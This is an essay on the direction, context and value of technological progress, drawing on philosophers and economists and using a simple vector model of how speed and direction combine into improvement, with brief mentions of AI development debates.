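# The direction, context and value of technological progress, and how to judge AI development

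## What it means to say that progress has a direction

Technological progress, in everyday speech, is the growth over time of what people can do with tools, machines and methods. Its products vary widely, although politicians and economists often treat it as a single quantity and many people assume that more is better. Cities built sewers in the nineteenth century, and almost everyone today would call that progress. Physicists and engineers in the twentieth century built bombs that can destroy a city in seconds. The bombs took far more science than the sewers did, but few people would praise them in the same terms. *Which way?* (Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre, 2018) lists sewers and large gains in healthcare among the products of research, along with weapons of mass destruction, covert surveillance and new ways to avoid tax. It adds that military and security work is the largest single area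 of public investment in science and technology, which makes it hard to dismiss the bombs as an exception.

An engineer could describe a sewer completely, down to the slope of the pipes, without approving of it. Calling it progress adds the claim that people are better off with it, because fewer of them die of cholera. Weapons designers also speak of progress, but they may mean only that this year's warhead gives more explosive force per kilogram than last year's. A designer can consistently call that progress while hoping that nobody ever uses the warhead.

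### Two senses of one word

The word "progress" has two senses. In the neutral sense, it means movement along a path from an earlier stage to a later one, as when a doctor talks about the progress of a disease. In the approving sense, it means change for the better. A claim of progress in either sense is incomplete until it specifies the path, and a claim in the approving sense must also specify the standard by which the later stage is better.

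*The Idea of Progress*, a chapter in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, sorts the goals of progress into truth, ideals such as justice or freedom, and concrete outcomes that people can specify. Progress toward concrete outcomes is fairly easy to judge. Designers can agree on whether a warhead has become lighter, and a health officer can count deaths. But people disagree about ideals, including what freedom is and how much of it they would trade for something else.

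Two early twentieth-century writers thought this disagreement made ordinary talk of progress unjustified. The English essayist G. K. Chesterton, in *Heretics* (1905), called progress "a comparative of which we have not settled the superlative". He argued that people who disagree about law, property, liberty and sexual morality are not entitled to use the word, and that only groups with a shared moral doctrine are. The historian J. B. Bury, in *The Idea of Progress* (1920), took the idea to mean that civilisation moves in a desirable direction, and objected that nobody could know this without knowing exactly where it is heading. He therefore considered belief in progress an act of faith, like belief in personal immortality.

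Chesterton and Bury both ask for more than ordinary judgement needs. A liberal, a socialist and a monk have different pictures of the best life, but they can still agree that a city is better in one respect if fewer of its infants die of cholera. They can compare two states of affairs without agreeing on a final one. Chesterton and Bury have a stronger case when changes are large and mixed. If a new technology lengthens lives and also concentrates power in a few hands, it may count as progress by one standard and as decline by another, and further measurement can't determine which standard to use.

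### The claim in three parts

The word "progress" often covers several things that need separate names. An *advance* is any lasting increase in what people can do with technology, whether or not that increase is good. *Progress* is an advance judged by some standard, and a *standard* is the measure of better and worse that someone applies, such as welfare, freedom or survival. The *direction* of technology is which capabilities grow, and in what proportion to one another. Its *speed* is how fast they grow. If two countries expanded what their laboratories can do at the same rate, but one worked on vaccines and the other on nerve agents, they would match in speed and differ in direction. The *context* of an advance is the circumstances it arrives in: the technologies and safeguards that already exist, the institutions, who controls the new capability, and how fast people can adapt to it.

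In physics, a *scalar* is a quantity that has only a size, like temperature, while a *vector* has both a size and a direction, like wind. A sailor who knows only the wind's speed cannot tell whether it will help.

People who picture progress as a scalar can only choose between more and less of it. *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere*, in The New Atlantis, describes Marc Andreessen, the American venture capitalist who wrote the 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", as having a mental dial labelled "Progress" that he turns up as far as it will go. The dial is a critic's caricature, since a defender of speed may know that technology consists of many capabilities and think it best to push on all of them. But the scalar picture does appear in ordinary politics, where it narrows debate. Stirling (2009), in *Direction, Distribution and Diversity! Pluralising Progress in Innovation, Sustainability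 and Development*, complains of politicians who speak of "the way forward" without saying which way, and of debates that get no further than "how fast?" and "who leads?" Stirling and colleagues also describe how people who object to genetically modified crops or nuclear power get labelled "anti-science", because opposing one technology looks like opposing all progress if progress can take only one path.

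The alternative to the dial is a claim in three parts:

1. Progress needs a standard and a direction.
2. The value of an advance depends on its context.
3. So speed has no fixed value, good or bad.

Enthusiasts for speed can accept that progress needs a standard and a direction without accepting the rest of this argument. Their standard is usually growth in human welfare or abundance, and they believe technology is heading in the right direction by that standard.

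The claim that an advance's value depends on its context is a little harder to accept. A sewer that empties into a river just above the next town's drinking-water intake carries cholera to that town, but the same pipes would not if they emptied below the intake. Most people will readily accept individual cases like this. The general claim meets resistance from those who hold that some advances, above all advances in knowledge, are worth having whatever their consequences.

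The statement about speed is the one with consequences for policy, and people easily misread it. If an advance can do good in one setting and harm in another, getting it a year sooner may be a gain or a loss. Urgency can still be justified, since a vaccine that comes a year late is too late for the people it would have saved in that year. Nor does the statement favour caution, because slowness has no fixed value either. Someone could accept all three parts of the claim and still want nearly everything to go faster, believing that most advances help under present conditions and that people usually catch and correct the others. Evidence about history and present institutions can count for or against that belief. The three-part claim rules out only treating speed as a benefit before looking at what is speeding up, and where.

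### Where the idea comes from

French Enlightenment thinkers hardly treated the direction of progress as a separate question. Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a minister to Louis XVI, and the Marquis de Condorcet, who adopted many of Turgot's convictions, both expected knowledge to grow and human life to improve together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, they believed that free institutions allow gifted people to do science, that the growth of science in turn advances political freedom, and that the two together improve human life over the long run. Turgot held that despotism is bad for genius and that republics nurture it. Neither man expected progress to be smooth. They thought that errors come before truths, and that even war and conquest might help in the end by joining scattered peoples into larger political communities. Condorcet remained hopeful about France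 and humanity even though he wrote his essay on progress during the Terror, while hiding from arrest.

If a society that advances in one good will eventually advance in the others, it makes sense to ask only how far it has advanced. Neither author defined human well-being rigorously, perhaps because neither felt the need.

World wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage made this confidence look naive to many twentieth-century thinkers. Bury, writing in January 1920, had already noticed how many groups claimed to speak for progress, including supporters of liberty, democracy and socialism, admirers of war, and the new rulers of Russia, whose government Bury called a reign of terror. When such different groups all use the word, a listener learns very little from it about where any of them is going. Philosophers who defend the idea today generally claim less for it. According to the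 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that progress is possible, open-ended, local and non-linear.

Economists came to the question of direction through the study of growth. In the mid-1950s Moses Abramovitz and Robert Solow independently found that increases in capital and labour accounted for only a small part of the growth in American output. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* (Rosenberg and Stern, 2012) recounts that the early estimates left more than 85 percent of the rise in income per head unexplained. Solow's growth model attributed the remainder to "technical change", represented by a single number, *A*, with a size but no direction. Solow took its growth rate as given from outside the economy. Abramovitz was less comfortable with the remainder and called it "a measure of our ignorance".

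The phrase "rate and direction" came out of the effort to explain that number. In the spring of 1960 the economist Richard Nelson held a conference at the University of Minnesota for a group of scholars, nearly all of them economists, and their papers were published two years later as *The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity*. Nelson (1962), in *Introduction to "The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity"*, attributed the new interest partly to the unexplained growth and partly to the cold war, which had made military research a matter of national survival. They used "direction" to mean things that an economist could hope to count. Patent records, for example, showed inventors moving away from craft and simple mechanical engineering and towards industries based on physics and chemistry. One contributor, William Fellner, asked whether market incentives "slant" invention, so that high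 wages lead to machines that save labour and high interest rates lead to methods that save capital. His conclusions were mostly negative, but economists kept asking the question long afterwards. Rosenberg and Stern thought the volume mattered because it treated invention as something that economic conditions shape, whereas growth theory had treated it as coming from outside the economy.

The economists of 1962 had half of the modern idea. They treated direction as a fact about the world, with causes that people can study, and used the word as neutrally as the doctor uses "progress". The other half, a judgement on which directions are better, was mostly missing. When they asked what ought to happen, they tended to mean efficiency, in how to allocate research money and how to organise a laboratory.

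The comparison with a vector belongs to a more critical tradition. Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, writes that innovation is "better seen as a vector than a scalar". Stirling (2024), in *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality*, credits the same thought about progress and development generally to Norgaard (1994), in *Development Betrayed*, a book on how the modern promise of control over nature led to the brink of environmental and cultural disaster. Stirling's own concern is power. Those who profit from the favoured technology in a field, such as nuclear energy or gene editing, gain when everybody else sees its path as the only one. Stirling also distinguishes three meanings of direction: driving innovation towards a given end, steering it towards a chosen one, and keeping many possible ends in view. A reader can accept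 the comparison without the political theory, because it requires only that more than one path was open.

In November 2023 the idea reached a much larger audience through "My techno-optimism", an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, written in response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, expecting technology to make the future far brighter and feeling "very uneasy" about arguments for slowing it down. Yet "not just magnitude but also direction matters", Buterin wrote, because some technologies make the world better much more reliably than others, and some reduce the harm that others do. The essay then sets out a programme for favouring defensive technologies. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, agreed with much of it but warned against equating progress in technology with human progress. Nielsen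 pointed out that progress has sometimes meant giving up or restricting a technology, as with asbestos and with CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, and that some of the largest gains in history, such as voting and civil rights, were new social ideas and hardly technologies.

### Winning by definition

Nielsen's examples also show how broad the approving sense of "progress" can be. If a ban on asbestos is progress, then progress is whatever makes things better, and "progress is good" is true by definition. But the sentence then doesn't help anyone decide about a particular technology. Suppose an investor argues that progress is good, that a new kind of surveillance camera is technological progress, and that the camera is therefore good. In the first premise, "progress" means change for the better, while in the second it means that the camera can do more than the last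 one. Both premises are true in these senses, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The investor would still have to show that the camera makes things better, which was the point in dispute.

Andreessen's line that technology "is the spearhead of progress" invites the same mistake, since a reader can verify that technology is advancing and come away thinking they have also verified that the advance is good. Opponents of speed use the word in a similar way. The essay *Pausing AI is progress* argues that a halt in AI development could protect civilisation from a new danger, and asks, "What is this, if not progress?" If the danger is real and a halt would avert it, the halt is well worth having, whatever it is called. Calling it progress gives no further reason to a reader who doubts either condition.

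A writer can honestly reserve "progress" for good change, but must then leave open whether civilisation has made any. Bury openly accepted this consequence when he called movement in an undesirable direction "not Progress". It is inconsistent to define progress as good and also assume that the visible growth of technology is progress. A simple check is to replace "progress" with "advance". "Advances are good" is a claim that has to be argued for, and both sewers and bombs are relevant evidence.

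## Whether progress is good in itself

Sewers and bombs show that advances can have good or bad results. A separate question is whether an advance is worth having for its own sake. Philosophers call the value a thing has for its own sake its *final value*, and the value it has because of its results its *instrumental value*. On most accounts, money has only instrumental value, while happiness is the usual example of something with final value. If advances have final value, people have some reason to welcome every one of them, whatever its results.

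Progress in the approving sense is good by definition, so the question has to be about advances. Most people who have argued about it still say "progress" but use the word neutrally.

### Good of a kind

Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that a thing can be good only as a thing of some kind, such as a knife, a car or a burglar, and never simply good. Suppose one observer can see that a distant object is red but not what it is, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. They could not combine separate observations in this way to learn that it is a good car, because what makes a car good depends on what cars are. Geach thought that some nouns, such as "event", mean too little to supply a standard of goodness. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted to be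 worshipped, but Geach considered it senseless to ask whether it was a good event.

"Advance" is nearly as empty, since it doesn't specify what the new ability is for. If Geach is right, "advances are good" is therefore an incomplete claim.

Some philosophers think Geach went too far. Charles Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, points out that a person can consider a nuclear missile an excellent missile and also plain evil. That person is not complaining that the missile is inefficient, so "bad" must also have a free-standing use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, revised 2025) reports a linguistic defence of Geach from 2015 and a linguistic reply from 2024. But Geach and Pigden both accept that a thing can be good of its kind without deserving approval. Geach, for example, would not be commending a man by calling him a good burglar. On Pigden's analysis,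 even calling something good in the free-standing sense means that it meets some requirement supplied by the context. Someone who calls advances good must therefore still say which requirement they meet.

### Ends, means and conditions

Christine Korsgaard, in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), complained that philosophers had merged two distinctions. One is between ends and means, or final and instrumental goods. The other is between *intrinsic* value, which a thing has in itself, and *extrinsic* value, which it gets from some other source. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepted the separation but found gaps in it. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew of its powers, so instrumental value does not depend on anyone's valuing the thing. And a man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, which is to value it neither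 as an end nor as a means.

Technology offers good examples of final value with an outside source. Many people value the first moon landing for its own sake, apart from any useful products of the space programme. A tenth landing with the same equipment would mean less to them, so the value comes partly from the landing's place in history. The value of novelty in general must also have an outside source, since an invention is new only in relation to what people could already do. Some philosophers reject this kind of value. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker denies that the standard examples, which include the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, have final value. Others would attribute the value to the fact that human beings reached the moon for the first time, rather than to the landing itself.

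*Conditional value* is value that a thing has only when some further condition holds. Langton's example is Immanuel Kant's view of happiness. People want happiness for its own sake, but Kant held that it is good only when a good will accompanies it, chiefly because only a person with a good will deserves to be happy. On this view, a villain's happiness is not good. Advances might likewise be worth having for their own sake, but only if people survive them, or only if the people whose lives they change had some say in them.

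The claim that a thing can lose the value it has for its own sake when circumstances change is bolder than the claim that it can lose its usefulness. It isn't surprising, for example, that a sewer loses its instrumental value if it empties upstream of the next town's water intake.

Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, thought that a part keeps exactly the same value in every whole it belongs to, but that a whole may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable, although the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness of other things is often worth little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* describes how this view handles pleasure at someone else's suffering. The pleasure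 is still good, but it belongs to a whole that is bad enough to outweigh it. Someone could describe the ingenuity that goes into an instrument of torture in the same way.

### The case for valuing progress as an end

The economist Friedrich Hayek is an unusual advocate of progress because he admits so much against it. In *The Common Sense of Progress*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he writes that progress is "an involuntary affair" for most people, forcing unwanted changes on them, and that for some it may be "sheer tragedy". He suspects that if a majority were asked about every change, it would block so many that progress would stop.

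Hayek uses "progress" neutrally here, to mean the cumulative growth of knowledge and power over nature, and doubts that anyone can say whether it makes life better. People's wishes change along the way, so they have no fixed standard for comparing the new state with the old. Hayek thinks it is probably impossible to know whether people are happier now than they would be if development had stopped a thousand years ago, and adds that the answer "does not matter". He writes that "progress is movement for movement's sake" and values successful striving for whatever seems attainable at the time.

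Hayek immediately gives a reason for what sounds like a pure claim of final value. He says that people enjoy their intelligence in learning and in the effects of having learned something new. So he seems to value learning as an end, and movement because learning involves it. Moore distinguished the means to a good from its parts. If a good could exist without the means that now produce it, losing those means would take away nothing of value, but a good cannot exist without its parts. Movement is a part of learning, because nobody can learn something without moving from not knowing it to knowing it. This makes Hayek's position stronger than the usual claim that progress is useful, but it doesn't show that humanity as a whole must keep advancing. A student who learns calculus today learns something new without adding to what anyone else can do, and people would still learn in this way in a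 society that had stopped inventing.

Hayek's doubt about comparing old and new states is also too sweeping. Elsewhere in the chapter he welcomes the possibility of abolishing "starvation, filth, and disease", and it is hard to imagine people's wishes changing so that they would want those back. Most of the chapter defends progress by its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress presents Hayek's account as instrumental, with people refining their social technologies to satisfy human desires better.

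Perfectionists, in the philosophical sense, hold that a good life consists in developing and exercising the powers most characteristic of human beings. In *Analyzing Transformative Advances*, Amar Bhidé (2021) of Columbia University applies this idea to invention: "Creating new things, far beyond bodily needs, engages distinctively human capacities." These capacities include imagining, reasoning, questioning and cooperating. He compares innovators to mountaineers, who endure danger and pain to climb peaks because they are there. Many philosophers would agree at least in part. William Frankena's list of things that people have considered good for their own sake, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes knowledge, achievement, self-expression, and adventure and novelty, all of which inventors may find in their work.

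The perfectionist argument is probably the most persuasive case for final value, but it supports the value of inventing, not the value of the advances that result. The developers of ibuprofen screened more than 600 compounds over more than ten years, as Bhidé recounts, and produced a useful drug. Researchers who tried as hard to cure the common cold exercised the same powers but produced no cure. People can also receive an advance without inventing anything. Hayek imagines suddenly gaining access to the more advanced knowledge of people on another planet, which would be an enormous advance, but a perfectionist could not credit the receivers with achieving it. Discoveries that an AI system made with little human help would raise the same difficulty. Even when people do the inventing, how they organise it matters, because misused management techniques can, Bhidé warns, produce "mindless conformity"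 and destroy the adventure.

Some accelerationists value growth for its own sake. The Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, which is critical of both camps, describes a wing of the movement that regards human beings as products of thermodynamic laws, and AI as something higher that may need to take over from them. It quotes their description of "an optimization process" that creates "life which constantly expands". Someone with this view could count growth in intelligence, or in the energy that living and artificial systems use, as good even if it left no human being better off. The essay also describes other accelerationists, such as Marc Andreessen, who see AI as a powerful tool for satisfying human wants and so value growth as a means to that end.

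A tendency in nature is weak evidence of value. Bodies tend to decay, and nobody thinks that makes decay good. Energy use is especially implausible as an end in itself, since a city that heats empty buildings uses more energy and is no better for it. Growth in intelligence is more plausible, because almost everyone counts knowledge and understanding as good in themselves. But then intelligence matters for much the same reason as learning did for Hayek, and thermodynamics gives no further reason to value it.

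### Four histories

One way to test these arguments is to compare whole histories while holding welfare fixed. Imagine that in one history people go on inventing for ten thousand years, while in another they reach a comfortable level of technology early and stay there. The two populations are the same size and equally free and happy, and the same kind of natural disaster ends both histories on the same date. The people in the static history have lost interest in invention, though they don't forbid it.

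Many readers will still think the inventive history better. Since the example excludes the usual benefits of invention, their judgement gives some support to the idea that inventiveness has final value. But it doesn't refute those who count only welfare and so think the histories equally good. The judgement is also fragile, because readers can easily picture the static people as bored or oppressed, although the example rules that out. And if the static history is full of composers, poets and chess players who use their powers as fully as any inventor, a perfectionist has much less reason to prefer the inventive one.

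A reader might prefer the inventive history because it seems to improve over time. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, asks whether the value of a life is just the sum of the values of its days, and the same question applies to the centuries of a history. Someone who would rather have a life that improves than one with the same days in reverse order may want history to improve too. But that person values rising welfare, and invention matters only as one of its causes.

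Suppose that in another history people make as many discoveries as in the inventive one, and of the same quality, but the last discovery kills everyone after four thousand years. Almost everybody will judge this history far worse. Because the two are equally inventive, the comparison shows only that something besides inventiveness matters. To find out whether other things can outweigh inventiveness, we have to compare the ruined history with the static one that lasted ten thousand years. I expect most people would prefer the static one.

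People who agree on that preference can hold three different views about inventiveness. In the table, each history gets one point for every century of good life, plus ten points for inventiveness where the view gives credit for it. The table also includes a static history that a natural disaster ends after four thousand years. The numbers are arbitrary and only show where the views differ.

| View of inventiveness | Inventive, lasts | Static, lasts | Inventive, ruins itself | Static, ends early |
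|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no final value | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| It has final value, which other things can outweigh | 110 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| It has final value only if it does not bring ruin | 110 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

All three views rank the lasting static history far above the inventive one that ruins itself. Someone who denies that inventiveness has final value ranks the two lasting histories equally. The other two views differ only over the short histories, where people's judgements are unsteady. Some admire the doomed inventors' brilliance, while others see only folly. Most admirers would probably still admire these achievements if an asteroid had killed the inventors, so any condition on the value of inventiveness seems to concern what the inventions did rather than how long the history lasted.

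Moore would have reached the 40 in the bottom row differently. He could leave the inventors their ten points and subtract ten from the history as a whole, because there is something especially bad about people destroying themselves through their own ingenuity. Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, showed that changing the value of the part and adjusting the value of the whole can always give the same overall result. Philosophers still argue over which method is better. *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* defends Moore's, partly on the ground that letting the value of a part vary multiplies values needlessly. People choosing between technologies don't need to settle this dispute, since they are comparing whole outcomes.

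The three views are easy to confuse. Terrible harm from a technology shows at most that other things outweighed the advance's own value, though a critic may conclude that advances have no such value. The Cosmos Institute's warning against treating progress as "a self-evident end-in-itself" is compatible with all three views. All three also allow that an advance can be bad overall. The claim that speed has no fixed value depends only on that point, so its defenders can still accept that inventing is one of the best things people do.

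They do have to reject the view that inventiveness outranks everything else. Someone who gave inventiveness 70 points instead of ten would score the ruined history at 110 and prefer it to ten thousand contented years without invention. Few people would share that preference. Hayek's worries about war and the survival of civilisation would make little sense if he cared about movement alone, though his remark about movement might seem to imply that he did.

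### From the value of progress to the value of speed

Even if inventing has final value, it doesn't follow that people should do it sooner. Suppose that history will last 200 years and there are 1,000 important discoveries to make. At ten a year people finish in 100 years, and at twenty a year they finish in 50. They make the same 1,000 discoveries either way. Someone who shares Hayek's love of movement might even prefer the slower rate, because at the faster one people spend 150 years with no important discoveries left to make, instead of 100.

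If a good thing counts for more simply because it comes earlier, the faster history is better. But this applies equally to every good thing, including rest and friendship, so it gives no special reason to hurry invention at their expense. Many people also think that preferring good things sooner is a fact about human psychology and has no bearing on which history is better.

Mortality is a more serious reason to value speed. A woman with 30 years to live will see 600 discoveries at the faster rate and 300 at the slower. But someone born in the sixtieth year will see 400 at the slower rate and none at the faster, because the discoveries will have run out. Speed therefore moves the excitement of discovery from later people to earlier ones, which is an improvement only if the earlier people count for more. Finding a cure sooner is different, because it helps people who would have died waiting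 and later people still have it. This argument rests on welfare, so it would hold even if inventing had no final value.

Speed might also mean more discoveries in total. If the history lasts only 50 years, the faster inventors make 1,000 discoveries and the slower ones make 500. The faster ones also make more if the supply of discoveries never runs out. This argument works as long as going faster does not shorten the history. With an unlimited supply, the total is the yearly rate multiplied by the number of years, so if doubling the rate halves the time people have left, they lose half their future and make no more discoveries than before.

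Hayek's arguments for speed are separate from his case for the value of movement, and they are mostly about speed's effects. He reasoned that in a stationary society about as many people are falling as rising, so most people can share in success only if the whole society advances at "a considerable speed". He quoted Adam Smith's view that the labouring poor are happiest while a society is growing richer. This is a reason to go fast enough for most people to take part, which may be much slower than the maximum.

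Hayek also argued in 1960 that rich countries had, for the time being, no choice about moving fast. People all over the world had seen what the West possessed and wanted it for themselves, and he predicted that a serious disappointment would probably lead to war. But he expected that after a long period of worldwide improvement, people might again be free to choose their pace. On this argument, rapid progress could stop being desirable when circumstances change.

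The same book contains another argument for speed, in a note highlighted by Econlib's *More Highlights* (2017). Hayek quotes the physicist J. A. Wheeler: "Our whole problem is to make the mistakes as fast as possible." If people learn mainly by finding out where they were wrong, as Hayek believed, then earlier mistakes bring earlier knowledge. This is good advice in a laboratory, where a failed experiment takes an afternoon and everyone can see that it failed, but much worse advice when a mistake takes decades to show or could wipe out humanity.

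## Progress as a vector: how direction and speed combine into value

Whether going faster is better depends on where people start and which way they are heading. The model below uses a little mathematics to make that dependence exact. It is only an illustration, because its numbers are made up and nobody knows how to measure a whole society in the way it requires, but it helps separate the questions about speed that have answers from those that don't.

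### The formula

Suppose we could describe what a society is able to do with a list of numbers, such as how much steel it can make and how many diseases it can cure. The list is a point, *x*, in a space with one dimension per entry. As the society's abilities change, the point moves. Its velocity, *v*, is the list of yearly changes in each entry. The length of *v* is the society's speed, and the way *v* points is its direction.

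The standard comes in as a function, *V*, that gives every point a score, with higher scores for better states. The *gradient* of *V* at *x*, written ∇V(x), is a list of slopes, one for each ability. Each slope is the amount by which *V* rises for one more unit of that ability if the others stay the same. To find out how quickly things are improving, multiply each slope by the yearly change in the same ability and add up the results. Mathematicians call this sum a *dot product*:

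rate of improvement = ∇V(x) · v

Since a velocity is a speed combined with a direction, the same formula can separate the two:

rate of improvement = speed × (∇V(x) · u)

Here *u* is an arrow of length one that points in the direction the society is moving. Speed is never negative, so it can change the size of the result but cannot turn a loss into a gain. The sign comes from the part in brackets, which depends on the direction and also on the starting point, because slopes differ from place to place. If that part is zero, speed makes no difference.

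### A worked example

Imagine a region with a chemical industry. Its capability, *c*, is how much its plants can produce, and we can assume that they always produce that much. Its safeguard level, *s*, is the share of the harmful waste that the plants catch, from 0 to 1. Each unit of output brings one unit of benefit, and would bring three units of harm if the plants caught nothing. So

V = c − 3c(1 − s)

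This simplifies to c(3s − 2). The slope for capability is therefore 3s − 2, and the slope for safeguards is 3c.

Suppose the region starts at c = 1 and s = 0.5. The gradient there is (−0.5, 3), which means that more output makes things worse and better filters make them much better. If output grows by 0.1 in a year and the filters stay as they are, *V* changes by −0.05. If output grows twice as fast, the region loses 0.10 in the year. But if the region takes a step of the same length and splits it, raising *c* by 0.08 and *s* by 0.06, *V* rises by about 0.14, because the extra output costs 0.04 and the better filters gain 0.18. (The lengths match because 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.1².)

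If the plants already catch 80 percent of their waste, the slope for capability is 0.4, and the extra 0.1 of output that previously lowered value by 0.05 now raises it by 0.04. The slope changes sign at s = 2/3, where the benefit and harm of another unit of output cancel. Real technologies can reverse in similar ways, though the reversal here comes from the arithmetic alone.

The example also shows that calls to slow down or speed up are ambiguous. If output grows by 0.2 a year and safeguards by 0.02, the region initially loses about 0.04 a year. Halving both rates cuts that loss to 0.02 a year, but the region still follows the same path, at half the speed. Halving only the growth of output changes the direction, and the region initially gains 0.01 a year. People would call either change a slowdown. Doubling the growth of safeguards instead, which people would call an acceleration, works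 better than both, with an initial gain of 0.02 a year.

### Large steps

These sums use the slopes at the starting point, but the slopes change as the region moves. The resulting error is small for small steps. The exact gain from the split step is 0.154, against the estimate of 0.14, but the error from a large step can be enough to reverse the answer.

Suppose the region starts at c = 1 and s = 0.5 and gradually doubles its output, while its filters improve only to 0.6. Extrapolating from the slopes at the start gives a loss of 0.2. In fact, *V* dips from −0.5 to about −0.53 and then climbs to −0.4, because each improvement in the filters applies to more and more output. An advocate of speed could fairly cite such a case, since stopping halfway would be a mistake. By contrast, suppose the region starts at c = 1 and s = 0.8 and doubles its output while its filters slip to 0.7. Extrapolating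 from the slopes at the start now gives a gain of 0.1. *V* does rise for the first sixth of the way, and an inspector who checked early would report that the policy was working, but *V* then falls and the region ends up 0.2 worse off.

Some value functions don't have a slope at every point. If capability beyond some level allows an accident that kills everyone, *V* drops abruptly at that level, and the slope just below it may not indicate that the drop is near.

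### Why "how fast?" has no plain answer

The length of *v* depends on the choice of units. Suppose the region's inspectors start to record safeguards as a percentage, so that 0.5 becomes 50. The split step is now (0.08, 6), with a length of about 6, while the step in output alone is still (0.1, 0), with a length of 0.1. The two steps were equally long before the change of units, and now one is about sixty times as long as the other.

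Changing the units doesn't affect the rate of improvement. The slope for safeguards becomes 0.03 per percentage point, and the split step still gains 0.14. So people who agree on *V* can say whether things are getting better, and how quickly, in any units they like. But the speed of technology as a whole depends on the units, and so does the direction that brings the most improvement for a given speed. When *s* runs from 0 to 1, that direction is to improve the filters and do almost nothing else. When *s* runs from 0 to 100, it is to shut down plants, because a step of a given length now adds so little filtering.

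An index, a rule for combining many quantities into one number, solves the problem by fixing the units. Economists add cars to haircuts by weighting each by its price, which gives the total a definite growth rate. But the weights are a choice, and things that nobody sells get no weight unless someone assigns them one. A government could instead measure each step by its cost, which is a sensible way to compare programmes but measures effort rather than how far technology has moved. Any single score for AI progress involves similar choices.

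The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP, 2017) accepts that policymakers need concrete indicators but holds that these always give a narrowed interpretation of the aims behind them, so deciding whether a change is progress also takes "an intelligent conversation" about trade-offs. In *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality*, Stirling is more suspicious of such indicators. He criticises attempts to run sustainability policy from a "planetary dashboard" with a few simple measures, because a dashboard suggests a single driver in full control. He does not object to numbers as such, but favours methods that keep the dimensions separate and show how far a conclusion depends on hidden assumptions.

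### What the list leaves out

In 1921 Thomas Midgley Jr., a chemist at General Motors, proposed adding tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, which limits their performance and damages their parts. The additive made engines more powerful and reduced their fuel use, but lead is a poison that slows children's development. The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on threats to civilisation, opens a long critique of progress with this case. American cars put more than 200 million pounds of lead into the air in 1979, and the last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so in 2021. The project also cites an estimate that lead from all sources caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. It argues that people pursuing progress often harm whatever they left out when they defined and measured it.

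An omission like this is a missing dimension in the model. Suppose the chemical region's new filters produce a sludge that seeps into wells, and a complete value function would subtract 4*p*, where *p* is the pollution of the wells. If the split step also raises *p* by 0.05, the pollution subtracts 0.20 and turns a gain of 0.14 into a loss of 0.06, but inspectors who track only output and waste caught will still report a gain.

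Sometimes people leave a harm out because nobody knows about it. In other cases they know about it but conceal it, or don't care because it falls on somebody else. According to The Consilience Project, manufacturers have in many cases known about side effects long before the public did. More research can uncover unknown harms, but it does much less about indifference. In that case, the inspectors may have measured the wells accurately, and the fault is that *V* gives no weight to the people who drink from them.

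The project also claims that people are naive about a technology's total effects "more often than not". Its examples, which include asbestos, thalidomide and the painkiller Vioxx, can't support a claim about most technologies, because the project chose them for the harm they did. Side effects can also be good. Stirling notes that some of the World Wide Web's surviving openness derives partly from the secretive military purposes that first shaped the underlying network. The project's main case is artificial fertiliser, which has damaged health and the biosphere but has also greatly increased the world's food. Counting the damage lowers fertiliser's net value, but it is far from obvious that it makes that value negative.

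The project would count a change as progress only if people identified its side effects and dealt with them "as far as reasonably possible". The qualification is necessary because nobody could list every effect of a change. A workable rule might be to keep adding dimensions until no remaining one that seems likely to matter could reverse the verdict.

### Improvement without a destination

This arithmetic doesn't need a best possible state. The chemical region doesn't have one, because with perfect filters *V* equals *c*, and the model sets no upper limit on *c*. We can still tell whether a change makes the region better or worse, whatever state it is in. The philosopher Philip Kitcher takes a similar view of moral change, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "progress from" in contrast to "progress to". Progress *to* something means getting nearer to a goal, while progress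 *from* something means finding a better solution to an existing problem, though new problems may well follow. Kitcher's basic problem is the "altruism failure", in which members of a group disregard one another's interests. He thinks early human groups began to overcome such failures when they learned to follow rules, and nobody needed a picture of the ideal society to see that this helped. If he is right, progress doesn't require the known destination that Bury demanded.

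Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, also assesses progress without a goal set in advance. She regards antibiotics and digital communication as undeniable advances but denies that they automatically amount to moral or social progress. Moral and social progress depend on how a society changes, above all on whether it solves its problems by learning from experience. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) likewise think that the process matters. They imagine an architect who alters a design at random and happens to improve it. The house is better, but they deny that the architect has made progress. The formula cannot distinguish this architect from a skilled one who makes the same improvement, since *V* rises equally. The difference matters for prediction, because one lucky improvement gives no reason to expect another.

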